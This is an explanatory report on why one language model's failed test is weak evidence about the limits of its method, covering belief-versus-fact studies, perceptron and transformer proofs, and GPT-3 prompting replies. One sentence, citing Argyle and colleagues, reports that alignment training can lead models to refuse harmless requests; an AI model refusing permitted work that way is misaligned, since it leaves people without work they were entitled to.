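# Confusing one AI model's failure with the limits of its method

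## What it means to say that a model, or a method, cannot do something

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Nobody can tell from its design what it can do, so researchers test it with sums, puzzles or exam questions and count the right answers. A bad result doesn't establish a limit of language models in general, or of deep learning, the wider practice of training neural networks with many layers, though authors and reporters often present it that way. A newer model may pass the same test months later, but this doesn't show that the old model could have passed with better prompting, as some readers then conclude. Regulators and other researchers rely on claims about what the technology cannot do, so it matters which of those claims the evidence supports.

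A recent case shows how easily a finding about particular models becomes a claim about language models in general. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) took its title from a paper in Nature Machine Intelligence by Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford. In *Belief in the Machine*, an earlier version of the work, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) had already warned that models which miss these distinctions could do harm in medicine and law. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, a summary for journalists, the study used 24 models and 13,000 questions. The best-known weakness was narrower than the title. A user states a false belief in the form "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true, but the models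 too often answered no. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) presented the findings as "fundamental gaps in how language models understand human perspective", and The Independent reported the researchers' call for companies to improve their models "urgently". The Scimex summary even reverses the result, saying the models "failed to correct the false belief", when the problem was that they corrected the belief instead of confirming that the user held it.

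Nine months later Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, put the same kind of question to ten open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. When the claim was false, the models got 48.3% right, averaged over four ways of stating a belief. Adding an instruction that forbade fact-checking raised that to 80.7%, while adding one that required it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. The models' written reasoning fits this pattern, since accuracy on false claims was 25.1% when they set about checking the claim in their reasoning and 75.8% when they did not. So when asked differently, these ten models could do much of what they had seemed unable to do.

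That does not refute the original finding. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, and about a fifth of the answers stayed wrong even with the helpful instruction. A defender of the first study could also object that the instruction helps the model too much, since working out what the user is asking is arguably part of the skill.

In this report, a checkpoint is one fixed set of trained weights, such as a dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A method is a way of building models (an architecture, a training objective and a kind of data) that many checkpoints share, and a paradigm is a broad family of methods, such as deep learning or large language models. Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a performance out of a checkpoint without changing its weights. It includes the wording of the prompt, worked examples, repeated sampling, tools, and the scaffold, which is software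 that calls the model repeatedly or checks its output. A model-level claim is about one checkpoint under stated conditions, while a method-level claim is about any model the method could produce.

Overgeneralised failure is the mistake of concluding that a method cannot do something because one or a few checkpoints failed to do it. Misattributed success is the mistake of treating a successor model's success as proof that the earlier model only needed better elicitation, even though the successor is a later checkpoint with different weights.

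### What "can" holds fixed

Part of the confusion comes from the word "can". In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis argued that saying something can happen means that it is consistent with certain facts, and that context determines, sometimes poorly, which facts those are. An ape can't speak Finnish, but Lewis could, if we consider only his larynx and nervous system. He couldn't if we also consider that he had never learned the language. Both statements about Lewis are true because the second takes more facts into account.

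The example applies fairly well to AI. The ape is like a method whose architecture rules the task out. Lewis, who never learned Finnish, is like a checkpoint that never had the right training, although another checkpoint of the same design might have had it. A fluent Finn who can't speak because of stage fright is like a model that can do the task but whose ability the test fails to elicit. Lewis also wrote that "we often try and fail to do what we are able to do." All three would stay silent in Helsinki, so we can't tell from a test result alone which kind of failure occurred.

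Lewis's account is incomplete as a definition. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, reads "fits with" as logical compatibility and points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, even though nobody does it. For our purposes, we can repair the definition by holding fixed how learning and larynxes actually work, along with the particular facts. Lewis's observation that the meaning of "can" shifts with what the speaker holds fixed still holds after this repair.

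Philosophers of machine learning have since proposed an account of what it means for a model to be able to do a task. On this account, the model is its architecture and weights, while the prompt, the sampling procedure and the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into the units a model processes) are background conditions. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct over many questions whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. Being directed at the task is a minimal substitute for "trying", and it can be tested by checking that the output changes when the substance of the question changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets 23 + 34 right, but it still answers 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so it was not adding. The condition also means that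 some wrong answers don't count against a model's ability. If a user wants to know whether they stated a belief in X, and the model instead checks whether X is true, it is not working on the belief question, and its wrong answers are weak evidence of whether it can keep track of beliefs.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar distinction in engineering terms. It calls a capability latent if prompting the model or steering its internal activity brings it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. Training changes the weights, so a capability gained through training belongs to a new checkpoint.

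### One failure and one success

The logic is short enough to write down. Fix a task and a pass mark, say 90% of a fresh set of questions, so that a lucky guess does not count as success. Let S(m, e) mean that checkpoint m passes under elicitation e. With ∃ for "there is some", ∀ for "for every" and ¬ for "not", the two method-level claims are:

- The method can: ∃m ∃e S(m, e). Some checkpoint that the method could produce passes under some elicitation.
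- The method cannot: ∀m ∀e ¬S(m, e). No such checkpoint passes under any elicitation.

Between them sits the model-level claim that a particular checkpoint m0 can do the task, ∃e S(m0, e).

Suppose a team tests one model with one prompt and it fails. We would expect this if the method cannot do the task, but it could also happen if the method can, because another checkpoint or another prompt might succeed. The same model might even succeed with a different prompt. Overgeneralised failure is concluding from this one pair that every checkpoint the method could produce would fail with every prompt. No finite number of failed tests can prove that, since the method could always produce another checkpoint. Establishing it requires a proof, or at least a good account of the mechanism that blocks success.

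Now suppose a successor, m1, passes under e1. S(m1, e1) refutes the claim that the method cannot do the task. It logically implies nothing about whether m0 can succeed under some e, written ∃e S(m0, e), because m0 and m1 are different models with different weights. Misattributed success is the mistake of treating them as the same model.

The refutation holds only if m1 comes from the method in question and e1 is a kind of elicitation that the claim covered. If the successor had an extra stage of training, its success refutes "no language model can do this" but not "no model trained only to predict text can do this". If e1 included a calculator, the success does not refute a claim about unaided arithmetic. People who write that "LLMs cannot" do something seldom say which checkpoints and forms of help they mean, and much of the argument after a counterexample is about what they meant.

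With one old and one new model, and one old and one new way of asking, there are four experiments to run:

| | Old elicitation (e0) | New elicitation (e1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model (m0)** | S(m0, e0): the original test | S(m0, e1): the old model with the new prompt or tools |
| **New model (m1)** | S(m1, e0): the new model under the original conditions | S(m1, e1): the new model with the new prompt or tools |

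A typical dispute fills only two of the cells. The original paper reports a failure at the top left and the reply reports a success at the bottom right, so both the weights and the prompt have changed. The effect of elicitation is the difference across the top row, where the weights stay the same, and the effect of the model is the difference down the left column, where the prompt stays the same. Nguyen and Salim filled the top row for each of their ten models, so the rise of 32.4 percentage points is entirely an elicitation effect.

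The remaining two cells can come out in any combination. If the old model passes with the new prompt and the new model passes with the old one, either change was enough. If both fail, the task needed the new model and the new prompt together, so the success can't be credited to one rather than the other. People who misattribute the success assume the result in the top-right cell, where the old model gets the new prompt, without testing it. A pass would show that the old model only needed better elicitation. A failure would be evidence against that, but not conclusive, because another prompt might still work. Once a developer has withdrawn the old checkpoint, nobody outside the company can run the experiment.

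### How much a failure is worth

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a single failed test item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". That is fair, but each observation is still evidence, and how quickly that evidence accumulates depends on what the rival explanation predicts.

Take two hypotheses. On the first, the method cannot do the task, so every model fails. On the second, the method can do it, but nine out of ten early models fail anyway. The second is not far-fetched. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, written when he worked at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, noted that a model will often fail a task consistently while a new one, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. The weight of one failure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the failure on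 the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second:

P(failure | the method cannot) / P(failure | the method can, but most early models fail) = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

Someone who began with 50% confidence in "cannot" should raise it only to about 53%.

Twenty-four failures, the number of models in the Stanford study, look far more impressive. If each were an independent trial, the ratio would be 1 / 0.9²⁴, or about 12.5, and confidence would rise to 93%. But models of the same period learn from much the same text, share most of their design, and in a single study they all get the same prompts. Suppose the 24 are worth only three independent trials. Then the ratio is 1.37 and confidence stops at 58%. (The numbers are invented; the sensitivity to them is the point.)

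A failure is stronger evidence against a method when the optimistic hypothesis predicted a pass. If testers choose the strongest model, try many prompts in good faith and remove distractions, so that a capable method would fail only one time in five, a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability that the method is incapable from 50% to 83%. That failure is stronger evidence than failures by many models that all received one careless prompt.

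How a researcher should respond to a failure depends on its cause. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for political and social scientists, lists four possibilities. The task may be beyond any language model, in which case the researcher needs a different tool. It may be beyond the particular model, for instance because its training data held very little of the language it has to translate, and then the remedy is to try other models. Alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, may also have led it to refuse harmless ones. A different prompt or model may avoid this, or the researcher can fine-tune the model (train it further). Finally, the model may be capable of the task but need a better prompt.

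It is true that language models as a method cannot do a task only if the task is beyond any language model. When the gap is specific to one model, that model fails however it is prompted, but another checkpoint succeeds. When the problem is a poor prompt, the model can do the task, but the tester has not found a prompt that works. The same is usually true when alignment training interferes, unless only fine-tuning can fix the problem. Fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, so its success is only indirect evidence about what the old one could do.

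Argyle and colleagues warn against misreading a failure in either direction. Overinterpretation mistakes a low-level fault, such as a bad prompt, for a fundamental incapacity. They ask anyone who claims an incapacity to rule out the other causes first. Underinterpretation mistakes a deep limitation for a prompting problem, which leads researchers to put effort into an improvement that may never come. Misattributed success encourages underinterpretation, because the later model's success makes it seem that the old one will work with a little more care.

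Their own example shows how hard the sorting is. They list the public failure of several models to count the r's in "strawberry" under tasks beyond any language model. Two months later, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explained the same failure differently. A model may receive the word as three units, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so cannot see the letters directly. The paper compares this to a limitation of perception more than of thought. If that is right, a prompt that spells the word out letter by letter supplies what the tokeniser removed, and the failure belongs much lower on the list. The paper's general rule is that failure on a task counts against a capacity only when no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity.

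Argyle and colleagues want researchers to report at least which model they used, the date, how they accessed the model, all its settings and the complete prompt. These details specify m0 and e0. Without them, nobody can later change m0 or e0 while holding the other fixed.

### Do successes teach more than failures?

In 2022, in work on what neural networks can reveal about how people learn language, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman wrote that "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results". A success shows that at least one neural network can do the task. A failure might reflect a weakness of neural networks as a class or merely the imperfect state of current ones, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. Bowman later made the same point about language models, with a qualification. He wrote that even consistent failure by one model is far from enough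 to show that no other model can succeed, but that a single success, especially one picked for a demonstration, is not strong evidence of a general ability either. He has more trust in positive results on well-designed measures.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that failures are more informative than successes. Their first reason is practical: passing a test proves that a model has an ability only if the test can't be passed without it, and many tests can be. BLiMP, built by Warstadt, Bowman and others, presents pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes a pair by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One part is supposed to test whether a model can match a verb to a subject some distance away, but Kodner and colleagues found that the subject is right next to the verb in two thirds of those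 sentences. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model could therefore score 100% by following that rule, with no grasp of sentence structure. They cite a worse case from tests of question answering about images, where models scored 52.9% when given only the four answer options, without the picture or the question. Guessing would score 25%.

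*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) raises the same objection to the existence proof, arguing that a positive result is "inconclusive at best" if there is an unrecognised way to succeed that is nothing like the human one.

Shortcuts make a pass weaker evidence that the method can do the task, and the likelihood ratio measures how much weaker. The earlier assumption still applies: if the method can do the task, one early model in ten has the ability. If a model without the ability passes by a shortcut one time in a hundred, a pass is about 11 times as probable when the method can do the task as when it cannot. A failure is still 1.11 times as probable when the method cannot do the task as when it can, so Warstadt and Bowman are clearly right that a success teaches more than a failure. At a shortcut rate of 30%, the ratio for a pass falls to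 1.23. At about 47% the two ratios are equal, and above that a failure teaches more than a success. Which result teaches more therefore depends on the test, and the BLiMP agreement sentences show that a widely used test can have a shortcut rate above that threshold.

The second reason that Kodner and colleagues give has less force outside linguistics. Two systems can behave alike and work differently inside, as a digital and an analogue clock do, so a network that handles grammar perfectly might still reveal nothing about how children learn it. This is a good objection to using the network as a theory of the human mind, but not to the claim that the network can do the task.

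Kodner and colleagues also claim less from a failure than their heading suggests. They say a negative result shows that a particular model, in a particular learning setting, is not a good model of human cognition, and they grant that it cannot dismiss neural networks as a class. They base their claim about the class on a longer record. Children learning English go through a stage of saying "feeled" for "felt", and much more rarely make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing". Neural networks have failed to reproduce that pattern of errors since the 1980s, through several changes of architecture and an enormous rise in raw accuracy. Networks built in different ways over four decades are much closer to independent trials than two dozen chatbots from the same period, so this is about as strong as evidence from failure can be without a proof. Kodner and colleagues conclude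 that the fault probably lies in neural networks as a class, but add that an architecture not yet invented might still overcome it.

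## Proofs of limits: the perceptron in 1969 and the transformer today

A proof can rule out every checkpoint that a method could produce, which no number of failed tests can do. Neural network research has two well-known sets of such proofs. One dates from 1969 and is about the perceptron, an early learning machine. The other is recent and is about the transformer, the architecture of today's large language models. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but people have applied it to far more systems than the theorems cover.

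### One threshold unit and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its input is a "retina", a grid of points that are each on or off. Each association unit is connected to some of these points and fires or doesn't fire according to a fixed rule. An output unit multiplies each association unit's signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only these weights, which is why people call the perceptron a single-layer machine. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights solves a task, his training procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

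That guarantee is worthless when no such setting exists, and the simplest example is exclusive-or. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, feed straight into an output unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute exclusive-or it must fire when exactly one input is on, so the weights have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Both inputs off, no firing: 0 ≤ θ
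- Only the first on, firing: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on, firing: w₂ > θ
- Both on, no firing: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more data or longer training can't help.

One extra hidden unit solves the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) illustrates this with a network whose hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit's signal with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

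| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of points that are on is odd. The two-point case is trivial for a full perceptron, because one association unit could take input from both points. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, therefore asked how much of the retina the association units need as input. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any one association unit takes input from. They had to limit this number, because a unit connected to the whole retina could do the entire task itself.

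For parity they proved that the order must equal the size of the retina. In outline, the proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are on. If some perceptron computes parity, we can average it over every rearrangement of the retina and get another that also works. In the averaged version, the weighted sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on. If no unit looks at more than k points, that sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m rises from 0 to n, the size of the retina, the sum has to cross the threshold n times, upwards at each odd number and downwards at each even one. A polynomial that does this has degree at least n, so k is at least n.

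Their other famous result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each association unit receives input from only a small circle of the retina. Minsky and Papert took a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any unit to cover both. A certain change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a certain change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. Each change alone must raise the weighted sum above the threshold. Both together raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs. If units can instead receive input from anywhere on the retina, but only from a limited number of points, the order needed grows with the size of the retina. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units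 would each need input from many hundreds of points.

These are method-level results because they hold for every setting of the weights. They also depend on the restriction. Minsky and Papert's list of perceptron families includes the Gamba perceptron, in which each association unit can take input from every point but must itself be a threshold unit. That is a two-layer network, and it can compute parity for a retina of any size. The first association unit fires when at least one point is on, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their signals have weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The total is 1 when an odd number of points are on and 0 when an even number are.

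The book has no theorem about learning in networks with several layers. Near the end, Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to support or reject that judgement. They questioned whether the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to such networks, but they did not doubt that the networks could represent complicated functions. Just before that passage, they warned that a network with no restriction except the absence of loops would be too general, raising "the monster of vacuous generality" (reproduced in Quotewise, a collection of quotations).

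Minsky and Papert were partly right, since backpropagation, the procedure that made networks with hidden layers trainable in the 1980s, has no general guarantee like Rosenblatt's. It works well enough without one, and nearly all of today's AI depends on it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was a bad guess, though Minsky and Papert labeled it as a guess.

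### Did the book end the first wave of neural networks?

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the perceptron debate, and the dates he collected don't fit well with the popular story of how the perceptron lost its funding. In the Open University's version of that story, the New York Times promised its readers a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence, the perceptron fell short, and the 1969 book often gets the credit for ending its funding.

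Researchers already knew about these limits. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain them in a review published in 1961. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, and he called telling a figure from its background, which is close to the connectedness problem, one of the two most baffling. Researchers knew that hidden units would help, but nobody had a reliable way to train them. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group tried repeatedly and failed. Around 1965 they turned to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines, where the training rule they had invented for single-layer networks worked very well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up at about the same time. Its members hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the programming language LISP, and went on to build a robot, Shakey, using the rival approach of symbolic AI, in which knowledge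 is represented as explicit symbols and rules. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before the book came out.

So the book's publication can't have started the decline, but its arguments may have contributed. Minsky had published an attack on perceptrons in 1961 and had advised the Stanford Research Institute group, and Olazaran thinks he probably influenced the group's change of direction. The evidence is incomplete, because the interviews took place about twenty years after the events and Rosenblatt had died in 1971.

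Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons "but our book put a stop to those". Papert wrote in 1988 that the AI field had taken their work "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad", and he protested that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons can do. One is recognising convex shapes, which takes an order of only three. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had objected to this broad reading of the book as early as 1970, complaining in a review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". The work did not stop completely. A small number of researchers in Europe, the United States and Japan carried on through the 1970s, far from the main centres of AI.

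Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the sweeping interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to establish it as the legitimate approach. This is a plausible explanation for extending the results from one layer to all neural networks, since no theorem justified doing so. He goes further, arguing that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling, which is too strong a claim about the theorems themselves. Block replied to the parity result that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair point about how much parity matters, but it doesn't affect the proof. Most likely, the book helped to finish off a field already in trouble, and its authority came from theorems about a machine that the field's leading researchers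 were trying to move beyond.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, using a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions, a step called attention, and then transforms that information. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

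Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what one such pass can compute. They assumed that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but not to store a long text in a single number. Under that assumption, every task a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰.

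TC⁰ consists of the tasks that shallow circuits of threshold gates can solve. Each gate turns on when at least a set number of its inputs are on, much like Rosenblatt's output unit. As the input gets longer, the circuit may grow wider, up to a fixed power of the input length, but not deeper. The theorem also requires that a simple program can generate the circuit for each length. Parity is in TC⁰, as the two-layer network with alternating weights shows. The transformer is in TC⁰ because it handles all positions at once in a fixed number of layers. A circuit of fixed depth can carry out each layer's arithmetic, and stacking a fixed number of such circuits still gives a fixed depth.

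Tasks in which each step depends on the previous result seem to fall outside TC⁰. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. If TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer can do this correctly in one pass for lists of every length. Under a similar assumption, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have the same weakness. Parallelism makes training on a huge scale affordable, so the weakness could be inherent in scaling models up.

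*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to far higher numerical precision than anyone could use in practice, so more precise arithmetic would not remove it. But the result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer might solve the same problems when the inputs are short. They also say that letting a model read its own earlier output while it generates text "would violate our formal setup", and an ordinary chatbot does this from its second token on.

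### What changes when the model writes out its steps

With a chain of thought, a model tracking the five cups can write down their arrangement after each swap. A single pass can easily work out each new arrangement from the previous one and the next swap. The model has no more layers than before, but the text stores the result of each step, so the length of the computation grows with the length of the output.

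In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that how much power a transformer gains from generating intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC⁰ | Parity |
| About log n | Only tasks that need very little memory (the class L) | No task known to benefit |
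| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some others | The five cups |
| About n² | Among other tasks, finding whether one-way links connect two points in a network | Route-finding through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the tasks solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | Systems of linear equations |

The main step in the proof is to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For any Turing machine that finishes in t steps, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that does the same work with t intermediate tokens, each recording one step. The transformer reads the machine's tape by using attention to look back to the last time the machine wrote at that place. They also proved that, on an input of length n, a transformer with t intermediate tokens can do no more than a Turing machine could do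 in roughly t² + n² steps. Extra tokens therefore add computing power, but only a limited amount. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of tokens has no length limit. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, in which a chain of thought lets a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

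The 2022 theorem covers every checkpoint m but only one kind of elicitation e, in which the model answers immediately. Letting the model write before it answers changes only e.

The positive result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The same problem defeated Widrow's group in the 1960s. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a chain whose length is some power of n may take far too much computation to run on a large model.

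### "Hallucination Stations"

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes the much broader claim that language models and agents built on them can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor check whether others have done them correctly. Varin Sikka is at Stanford, and Vishal Sikka runs the AI company Vianai. Vishal Sikka said of AI agents, "There is no way they can be reliable," in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*.

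Their argument starts from the fact that a transformer reading N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs about N²·d operations, however hard the question is. They measured this on a small Llama model, which ran 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. They reason that a model cannot correctly do a task that requires more operations than it performs. They state as a theorem that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They cite as proof the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, under which a computer given more time can solve some problems that it can't solve with less.

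The premise is true for a single pass, but the theorem doesn't follow from it. One of their examples is the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n², and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. That is more than n³. For two matrices of 100 by 100, the task needs a million multiplications, and the formula allows 400 million times d. By the Sikkas' own count, then, the model has operations to spare on a task that their theorem says it must get wrong. (Having enough operations doesn't mean a model will get the answer right, only that this argument can't show it will fail.)

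Another example is the task of listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n. There are nᵏ of them, which soon becomes enormous as k grows. The paper says a model also can't handle variants of the task, such as finding how many strings there are. But that answer is nᵏ, which a pocket calculator can compute. The paper treats counting the strings as equivalent to listing them, though counting takes far less work.

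The time hierarchy theorem can't close these gaps. It guarantees that some hard problems exist, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication is one of them, and there are methods faster than n³. It also doesn't show how often a user would meet such a problem. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) calls for caution about the practical meaning of theorems proved by diagonal arguments, which are also used to prove the hierarchy theorem. As the paper's title indicates, a model can be bound to make some errors and still make them very rarely.

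Their argument about checking has a similar problem. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they say, an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes. That figure assumes the agent can take no shortcuts. A standard dynamic-programming method needs roughly n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20. No known method can solve large enough versions of the problem, but that limit also applies to ordinary software and human planners, so it isn't evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

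The most important objection is that a model can write more than one token. A response of T tokens takes T passes, and the length of the prompt doesn't determine T. The Sikkas consider whether reasoning models, which generate long chains of thought before they answer, escape the limit, and write that "intuitively we don't believe they do". Like Minsky and Papert, they have a theorem about the restricted machine and an intuition about the extended one, but this time the answer had already been published. The first of their two reasons is that the basic operation is as limited as before. But a computer's processor also does very little in a single step, and Merrill and Sabharwal had shown two years earlier that enough limited operations in sequence can solve every problem in P.

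Their second reason is better. Real token budgets are finite, and some tasks need more steps than anyone will pay for. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound supports this, because it limits how much computation t tokens allow, so no affordable chain can cover a task whose steps grow exponentially. Long outputs also give errors more chance to accumulate, a problem central to the later dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

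Tools further weaken the conclusion about agents. A model can write a ten-line program to multiply matrices, run it, and get the answer without doing the multiplications itself. The Sikkas accept that several models working together can achieve more than one, and they mention combined systems as a way around the limits. Yet their theorem is about "an LLM-based agent" and doesn't exclude tools, which most agents have. Whether the model deserves credit for work done by a program is a separate question, which comes up again with planning.

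A narrower limit still applies when a model has to answer at once, because it does the same amount of work on an easy question as on a hard one of the same length. If someone asks for only the answer to a long calculation, the model must rely on memory, a shortcut or luck. Asking a second model to check the answer under the same restriction may not help, since it can do no more work than the first.

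### Is the class in the theorem the class in the headline?

In the summary of their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal write that, if a standard conjecture holds, transformers "cannot even accurately solve linear equalities". In their 2023 paper, they write that transformers can solve them with a polynomial number of steps. Both statements are correct, because the first is about models with limited precision that answer in one pass, and the second is about models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Someone who read only the first summary could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that a chatbot will never be able to solve large systems of equations.

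Readers can test a headline by replacing its broad terms with the theorem's definitions. "Neural networks cannot compute parity" becomes "a perceptron with one trained layer cannot compute parity unless one of its association units receives input from every point". "AI agents cannot be reliable" becomes "a model cannot carry out a computation that needs more operations than it is allowed to perform". The perceptron result was a real discovery about a machine that researchers were already trying to improve on. The limit on operations applies to every computer, and whether it matters for a particular agent depends on how many tokens and which tools the agent has.

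## GPT-2, GPT-3 and Chinchilla: failures answered by a new prompt, a new model, or both

Most claims about what language models cannot do rest on a list of wrong answers from one or a few models, rather than on a theorem. Between 2020 and 2022, several of these lists drew replies that reported correct answers to the same questions. Some replies kept the model and changed the prompt, others kept the prompts and changed the model, and one changed both, but readers tended to treat them all as the same kind of evidence.

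### GPT-3 and the eyes of the sun

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected testers in the summer of 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict how a text continues, so to get an answer, testers had to write a text that an answer was likely to follow. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) used the prompt OpenAI suggested for this: five ordinary questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, each with its answer. He then added his own questions.

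GPT-3 did well on trivia and many common-sense questions. It answered, for example, that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. But it also answered nonsense questions and, when asked, replied that it understood them. It answered that the sun has one eye, that a blade of grass has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

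Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question is nonsense. He qualified this claim about the model, warning that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt and pointing out that his own prompt contained no example of a nonsense question. In the same blog post, he made a much broader claim about neural networks. GPT-3 had answered that the number before 10,000 is nine thousand and ninety-nine, and he put this down partly to "the architecture of neural networks themselves", since he knew of no network that had learned to add or multiply long numbers from examples. The replies to the post dealt with his claim about nonsense questions.

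Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, began the prompt with a short description of a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then started to reject nonsense questions like those it had been answering. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts, so he didn't find this one through a long search, though he might have been lucky.

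Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested the fix with more examples in the prompt and a wider range of questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only one about how to calculate the volume of a square, which people get wrong too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it wrongly flagged were questions nobody could answer, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is. GPT-3 therefore rejected 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones, whereas it would have rejected both equally often if it had been saying "yo be real" at random.

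GPT-3 did less well than Sabeti's totals suggest. It at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and then counted the question as a success. He also rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense as eight sensible questions, which he left out of the totals. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It was clearly reacting in part to superficial resemblance to the nonsense examples. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because it dismissed a question about a pencil's kidneys and correctly answered the same question about a cow's.

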